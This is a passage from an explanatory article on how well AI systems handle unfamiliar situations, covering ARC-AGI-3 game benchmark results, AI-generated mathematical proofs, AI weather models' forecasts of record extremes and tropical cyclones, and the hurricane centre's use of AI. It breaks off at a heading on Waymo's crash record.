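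The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the scored puzzles secret so that models can't memorise the answers. But the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, and a developer could use a model to generate and solve millions more in the same style. The foundation believes that leading models did train on such data, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC-AGI puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or include a colour code. The model was therefore already familiar with the format, though the rule of that puzzle may still have been new to it.

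For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nothing moves until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five buttons, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, and they tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. They also compared the games with one another, and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

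Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. It keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

More than 450 members of the public tried candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says on this basis that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, and that only two players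 succeeded at each of the two hardest.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the median person who finished a level used $h$ actions and the AI used $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The test stops an agent after five times the human number, which would earn 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and time spent thinking between actions doesn't count at all. A low score can therefore mean that an agent was slow to understand the games, not that it never did. One that finished every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%.

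### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the hidden games. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. The figures below come from the foundation's paper, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, and a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the maker's memory features |
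|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The list of scores does not label the set-ups. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is in the last column because it is well above the model's standard score.)

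The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the standard set-up, which deletes the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the moves and any brief notes the model wrote in its reply. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the oldest entries are deleted too. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 40 pictures. Some levels take a person 50 actions, so a model can easily lose the record of how a level began before finishing it.

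The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's maker already offers its customers. It carries the model's private reasoning over from one action to the next, and when the record grows too long, it summarises the older part instead of deleting it. In July, OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the human tests that an average tester would score 48% on the same games.

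Astra's results suggest that it scored lower in the standard set-up mainly because it lacked memory. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard set-up, it scored from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the highest. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2%, twice its score at the low setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the reply, which the standard set-up keeps.

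The higher score, achieved with the adapter, seems the better measure of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. The adapter contains no information about the games, and human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have pointed to Astra's reliance on proprietary software that rival developers can't use, which is a reasonable complaint about comparisons between companies. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general features that are open to all customers but rules out software built for the benchmark.

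There is good reason to rule out supporting software, because it can greatly raise a model's score on one game and make no difference on another. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to use three public games to build such software, then tested it on the other games. A program from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one of those other games, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

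### How the models played

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also reviewed 160 recorded attempts to see how the two models failed. Both had scored below 0.5%. Most often, a model noticed what a button did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one button rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern in the corner.

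The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. The game actually involved pushing and matching shapes, but the first level could be completed with the wrong theory. That theory failed on the second level, and Opus never recovered. The network that sorted stars and moons by position had made the same kind of mistake.

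The standard set-up may be partly responsible, because a model that loses its reasoning after each action will have trouble revising a theory. That could explain why Opus did not build on what it had noticed about the bucket, but it is a less convincing explanation for mistaking a new game for Breakout.

GPT-6 Astra kept much better notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, a little like algebra, to record where objects were, which rules it had worked out and what it planned to do next. One line gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, and noted that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Another listed three planned changes in order. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, and added others to handle combat, deal with moving guards and check its predictions against what happened in the game.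 The earlier models most needed this kind of checking, since Opus 4.7 kept its teleporting theory after the game had contradicted it.

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

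The comparison somewhat favors Astra. The testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had more reason to save time than actions. Astra had no time limit for each move, and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt. Still, the number of actions measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, and Astra used fewer than most of the people who finished the same levels.

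The games are also tidier than most real problems. They have fixed rules and a definite goal, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a player can explore without doing harm.

### Smaller models and the change of format

The smaller models of autumn 2026 did well on the grid puzzles and badly on the games. These figures from ARC Prize also include Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized model, for comparison.

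| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |

Haiku's fall from 61.3% to 2.8% shouldn't be treated as an ID–OOD gap, because the two tests require different skills. A grid puzzle presents all the evidence at once and requires one answer, whereas in a game the player must find the evidence, remember it over many actions and guess the goal, and loses points for every wasted move. A model could be bad at any of these even if the game's rules were ordinary. The grid puzzles had also been public since 2019, so familiarity with their format may have raised Haiku's score on them, which would explain part of the difference.

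Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 have nearly equal scores on both sets of grid puzzles, but their scores on the games differ by about 70 points. Some of that difference could come from the set-up, because Astra at its low reasoning setting scored 17.5% in one set-up and 98.0% in the other. But nothing in the grid puzzle scores suggested that these two models would perform so differently on a new interactive task.

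Specialised training can also produce a respectable score on the grid puzzles without much general ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Systems built for the ARC-AGI-3 games can do well too, as the winning competition entry scored 72.6%.

### Does new mathematics count as unfamiliar?

An open mathematical problem has no published solution that a model could have memorized. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026).

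Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes the result. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true in many published papers. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would not have proved the opposite.

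These results are strong evidence that models can do more than retrieve text from their training data, but weaker evidence about how they handle inputs far from the training distribution. Models have been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and a new theorem can be proved by combining familiar steps in an order nobody has tried. A new proof may therefore be closer to the dog in a raincoat than to the fox among cats and dogs.

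Mathematics also lets a model check its work. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. According to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is a century of work for a single agent. Developers can also use these checks in training to reward a model for each correct proof. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers, and mathematics offers both.

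Even when a computer has confirmed that a proof is correct, it can be unclear where its method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem was new either way, but the dispute affects how much credit the model should get for the invention.

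Progress has been more limited on elliptic curves, which are equations whose "rank" measures how rich their rational solutions are. Mathematicians don't know whether the rank can grow without limit. "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 within a few months, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The main question remains open, and the new record came from an old idea. This doesn't prove that AI can't invent a better method, especially given the new construction in the Unique Games proof.

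### Better generalisation or broader training?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, only with far more practice. He also suggested that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models can do very well on tests and then make basic mistakes at work.

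The scores below 1% in March 2026 seemed to support Sutskever, and the later scores count against any claim that models can't learn the rules of a new game quickly. But Sutskever's comparison is mainly about how much practice a learner needs to become good. Astra's action counts cover only what happened after the game started, so they don't measure how much it had already trained on similar games.

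ARC Prize considers the results real progress. It attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and it describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that people may look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, arrived. ARC Prize rejects that conclusion because the games are far more limited than the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize also sees the mathematics of 2026 as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and is meant to measure the ability to create new ideas.

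Another view is that fewer tasks remain unfamiliar because developers keep training models on more kinds of task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

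Guanghan Ning tested this idea with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, as though it had seen them before. In a game that combined rules in a less common way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole and compared this to coding, where models first mastered a few well-known tests and then became useful for a much wider range of work.

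Ning's comparison suggests that broader training and better generalisation may be hard to separate. Practising enough different games could teach a model to explore, keep notes and test its theories, and those skills would help in games unlike any it had practised. As with CLIP and sketches, users would benefit whichever explanation was right. The explanation matters most when someone needs a model to handle a kind of task that no developer has thought to include in training.

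One experiment that could help settle the question is to run models from before March 2026 with the memory features that helped Astra. If one of these models scored well, it already had the ability but could not show it in the standard set-up. If it still scored near zero, later training would be the likelier cause of the improvement.

A developer could also train two copies of a model, leave all game-like puzzles out of one copy's training data, and test both on the hidden games. A small difference in scores would support ARC Prize's reading, and a large one the view that models need practice on similar tasks. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models because they don't have the training data.

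ARC-AGI-4 offers a simpler check if its format stays secret until launch. If the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 score near zero on the first day and their successors score well within months, that will suggest that developers are still improving models on one kind of task at a time. High scores on the first day would be much better evidence that the models can handle something their makers had not prepared them for. A proper test of Sutskever's comparison would instead require a skill new to both people and models, and a count of all the practice each needed to learn it, including the models' practice during training.

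## Can AI forecast record-breaking weather?

Weather is a good test of how AI handles rare, high-stakes events, partly because researchers know what most AI weather models trained on. The usual source is ERA5, a public reconstruction of global weather since 1940 that combines old measurements with a physics model. Researchers can check whether an event has any precedent in those data, and they can remove the precedents and retrain the model. They can also compare its forecasts with later measurements. Extreme weather can be deadly. Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

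A physics-based weather model uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. It uses each prediction as the next input to extend the forecast to several days, and the whole calculation takes minutes. Forecasters often run a model many times with small variations. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and the differences between the runs show how uncertain the forecast is.

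AI models now beat the best physics-based models on most measures of average performance. But these averages barely reflect how well a model forecasts extremes, because even tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid.

### Deleting the strong storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI model handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the data contain no example. Real ones hardly ever occur, so the team created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data.

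They used FourCastNet, an AI model cheap enough to train many times, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five training sets:

- The full set contained all the data.
- The set without strong storms left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three steps on the scale of hurricane strength, and a quarter of the data.
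- The random set was equally small but kept all the strong storms.
- Another set left out strong storms only in the western Pacific.
- The last set left them out only in the North Atlantic.

The researchers trained five networks on each set from different random starting parameters, making 25 in total. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different versions of the weather. (ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the full depth of these storms, so the team counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.)

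The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, the paths of storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A forecaster seeing only these scores would not have foreseen the problem with Category 5 storms.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost every forecast from the networks trained on the full and random sets had Lee reaching Category 5 strength, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

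Across all 20 storms, when the forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks predicted some strengthening for about a day, which then slowed sharply near that threshold. When it began a day after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken, while the real storm was growing from Category 4 to Category 5. The predictions moved back towards strengths found in the training data, much as Kang and colleagues' image classifiers drifted towards a typical answer. Networks trained on the random set, which was just as small, did about as well as those trained on the full set, so having less data did not cause the errors.

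### Similar causes matter more than similar numbers

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because large mid-latitude storms can be just as deep. Having these low pressures in the training data did not help the networks forecast Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two kinds of storm work. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses and can have very low pressure with fairly light winds. Learning how pressure and wind develop together in one kind of storm therefore teaches a network little about the other.

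Removing strong storms from only one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also predicted strengthening for every storm tested in that ocean. Cyclones in the two oceans work in nearly the same way, so examples from one were useful in the other. The networks could have learned separate rules for each ocean, because the inputs indirectly reveal a storm's location.

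The networks did not need to learn the physics correctly to do this. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

where $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of low pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks with the full data broke this rule about as badly as forecasts from those without strong storms. The full-data networks still predicted Category 5 storms far better, so examples of strong storms made the difference rather than a better grasp of this balance.

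The experiment covers one fairly old AI model and one type of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they describe this as speculation. They also think some other types of extreme event may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Local records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied far more extremes in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. Checking twice a day, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

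A single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days, so the 162,751 records come from fewer separate events. There are still enough records to compare models in many climates and seasons, which studies of individual storms can't do.

The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, all three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all forecast ranges, and GraphCast and Fuxi also predicted temperature better at most ranges. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat every AI model at almost every range, by the most in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

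The AI models underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the old record, as though their predictions had a soft limit near each place's previous extreme. The errors of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the equations in HRES, which apply to unprecedented temperatures just as they do to ordinary ones.

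Choosing test cases by what happened can be misleading. A model that predicted record heat every day would do well on a test of only record days. The team therefore also counted false alarms. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a smaller proportion of HRES's warnings were false.

### Averages, single runs and ensembles

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison had been unfair. GraphCast and similar models train by minimising squared error. If $Y$ is the temperature that will occur and $m$ is the forecast, the expected squared error is

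$$E[(Y-m)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-m)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice of $m$ is the average of all the temperatures that might occur. HRES calculates one way the weather could develop rather than an average.

Suppose the evidence available three days ahead implies a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C, at a place where the record is 38°C. A perfect model of this type would predict the average, 35.8°C, so it would never predict a record in such cases, although one happens 30% of the time. A single run of a perfect physics model would predict 40°C, a record, in 30% of them. The AI model would predict fewer records because of what its makers trained it to predict, so the low count would not prove that it had failed to extrapolate.

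The earlier study supports this argument. Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast, whose training data included the years 2016 to 2021. It still did worse than HRES on the records of 2020, even though they were in its training data, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the gap.

But averaging doesn't explain everything either. In the example, when the temperature reaches 40°C, the average forecast is 4.2 degrees too low. A single run is exactly right 30% of the time and six degrees too low 70% of the time, so its error also averages 4.2 degrees. Since a single run's errors on record days are no smaller on average, HRES probably had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a tendency to forecast warmer temperatures. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of the European centre's physics ensemble more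 than 80% of the time. An ordinary ensemble member would be warmer than the average only about half the time.

In their own test, they avoided the problem by comparing the physics ensemble with two AI models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, which also produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. They used land temperatures from 2022 and again counted anything above the local maximum for 1979–2017 as a record. The table gives the results for heat records. A record counts as missed if it was hotter than every member of the ensemble had predicted. The last column compares the number of records that occurred with the number implied by the forecast probabilities three days ahead, so 100 would be ideal.

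| Ensemble | Records missed, at ranges of 12 hours to 5 days | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics with statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |

The statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusts the ensemble's average and spread at each place, as weather services routinely do. It reduced the physics ensemble's misses to about the AI models' level, so many of those misses came from errors that are easy to correct. But the corrected forecasts overestimated the probability of records. The AI models missed few records without overestimating it.

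The Brier score is a standard measure of how good probability forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. Correcting the physics ensemble lowered its score by 14%.

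Even AI models that predict only an average may contain more information about extremes than is apparent from their raw forecasts. If a model predicts 35.8°C every time there is a 30% chance of 40°C, someone who knows this can still issue a useful warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored such models after converting each forecast into probabilities in the best possible way. The AI models had more potential skill on record-breaking events than the physics-based models. This skill is only potential because the conversion uses the actual outcomes, which forecasters don't have in advance.

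### Which record of the weather is right?

Wessel and colleagues' results depend on which dataset they treat as the truth. For the table above, they used the European centre's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. That estimate contained 795,818 heat records in 2022, and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths out the landscape.

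When the researchers used ERA5 as the truth, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. The models still missed fewer records than the physics ensemble, but their Brier scores for records three days ahead were worse. Both had finished their training on the European centre's estimates, so they had learned to match those estimates. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics ensemble on 2020 heat records when judged against ERA5, but did worst when judged against the centre's estimates.

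The AI models again forecast records better than the physics ensemble when compared with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the records at stations were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. A station measures the temperature at one spot, while the forecasts describe squares about 28 km wide, so every model does worse against station readings. The station results are more relevant to someone who needs to know how hot a particular town will get.

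### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Heat is a relatively easy extreme to forecast because temperature changes smoothly from place to place. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested a harder one, tropical cyclones. They compared ensemble forecasts from GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with those from the European physics ensemble for cyclones from 2025. For each storm, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a probability map, then checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's true position.

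WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in this way, and GenCast did better for 78%. The AI models were also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, which are not rare even when the storm is.

Both AI models, however, underestimated the peak winds for roughly the first half of the 15-day forecasts, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had too little spread, so the true winds fell outside their range too often.

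Poor extrapolation may explain the weak winds, but so may the training data. ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in tropical cyclones, so a model can reproduce its training data faithfully and still predict winds that are too weak. Both models learned first from ERA5 and then from the European centre's sharper estimates, but the strengths of their storms remained closer to ERA5's.

The models also kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. Their storms were too weak, but those with lower pressure generally had stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the predicted winds and pressures separately, so that the overall weakness would not affect the comparison. The correlation between the ranks was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the European centre's estimates.

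An error this regular can be corrected. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), at the European centre, describe a simple adjustment in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. In tests on the 2025 season, it cut the error in strength forecasts from the centre's own AI model by a factor of three, according to hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

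### Unprecedented here or unprecedented anywhere

The four studies seem to disagree about whether AI can forecast unprecedented weather because they use "unprecedented" to mean different things. Zhang, Wessel and their colleagues studied local records. A temperature of 38°C would break the record in much of Siberia but is ordinary for a summer afternoon in Iraq. Sun and colleagues tested AI on storms stronger than any in the training data from anywhere in the tropics.

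A local record can be well within what a model has learned from other places. In April 2024, Dubai had rainfall far beyond anything in its history, and GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that models can handle a new event if it develops like past extremes in other regions. Sun and colleagues found a similar result when they removed strong storms in only one ocean from a model's training data.

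The dates of the training data matter too. A "record" in these studies is a value beyond anything from 1979 to 2017, but several of the models were also trained on later years.

| Study | Model | Training data run to | Test | Strong events removed from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | FourCastNet | 2015 | Category 5 storms, 2018–2023 | Yes |
| Zhang | Pangu-Weather, Fuxi | 2017 | Local records, 2020 | No |
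| Zhang | GraphCast | 2019 | Local records, 2020 | No |
| Zhang | GraphCast, operational | 2021 | Local records, 2020 | No |
| Wessel | GenCast, operational | 2021 | Local heat records, 2022 | No |
| Wessel | WeatherNext 2 | 2021 or 2022 | Local heat records, 2022 | No |
| Chalumeau | WeatherNext 2 | 2022 or later | Cyclones, 2025 | No |

One of the examples Wessel and colleagues use is Paris on 19 July 2022, when the temperature broke the 1979–2017 record. But Paris had been even hotter in July 2019, and GenCast's training data included that summer. The 2022 heat was therefore a record by the study's definition but still within the range of GenCast's training data, even for Paris itself.

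WeatherNext 2's score may be too high, because its training data may have included the test year, 2022. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), who built it, explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that they used 2022 to compare designs during development, then trained the final version on data that included 2022. It is unclear which version produced the forecasts that Wessel and colleagues tested. GenCast's forecasts for each year came from a version tuned only on data from before that year. It missed 11–21% of records, still far fewer than the physics ensemble, so the main finding doesn't depend on WeatherNext 2.

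Only Sun and colleagues made sure that the training data contained nothing comparable to the test storms. Testing on later years doesn't ensure this, and neither does the common practice of splitting the data at random, because both halves can contain similarly extreme storms (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, 2026). Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate. They suggest more experiments that retrain the model without extremes, and they leave open whether AI can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record.

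The best AI ensembles forecast heat that is new to a place at least as well as the uncorrected physics ensemble, and usually better, if that heat has precedents elsewhere or in recent years. In the only direct test on tropical cyclones stronger than any in the training data, an older AI model that predicts a single outcome failed seriously. Averaging over possible outcomes doesn't explain the failure well, because the same type of model predicted Category 5 storms fairly well when its training data included them.

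### In use at the hurricane centre

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in June 2025. Because these were live forecasts, their outcomes could not have been in the models' training data.

The centre's best-known success was its forecast of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. About three days before Melissa struck Jamaica, Google DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, according to Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (2025). For the first time, the centre predicted that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. Melissa's winds reached about 185 miles per hour, and its central pressure fell to 892 hPa, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

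Melissa was the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, but Hurricane Wilma, also in the Atlantic, was stronger, with a pressure that fell to 882 hPa in 2005. DeepMind's cyclone model had learned from a database of nearly 5,000 storms around the world. The database includes experts' estimates of each storm's strength, so the model did not have to rely on ERA5's winds, which are too weak. Melissa is good evidence that such a model can forecast a local record, though the hurricane centre and DeepMind warned against judging the model by one storm.

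Results over whole seasons are more reliable. Lowry reports that, through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts of storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the centre's official forecasts at five days. Its strength forecasts only matched the official ones in accuracy. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a system that combines several models and corrects their known biases. The European centre's AI model forecast paths very well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than assuming that a storm would behave like a typical past one.

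AI models can also change their forecasts abruptly. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted path jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved gradually east. DeepMind had the smaller average error, but officials making evacuation decisions also need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours. Physics-based models can do this too. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, they were the inconsistent ones, and the centre followed DeepMind closely. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models first sent Isaias towards Louisiana, while DeepMind correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

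The centre still combines both types of model, and people make the final forecast. Dan Brown, who heads its operations division, told AFP that specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Physics-based models are also worth keeping because AI models can share errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Agreement among several AI models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially for an event unlike anything in ERA5.

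## How do deployed systems cope with rare situations?

At the hurricane centre, people check the AI forecasts and issue the official forecast. Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so their software must handle most unusual situations itself, sometimes with advice from a remote worker. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, but in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard".

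### Waymo's crash record

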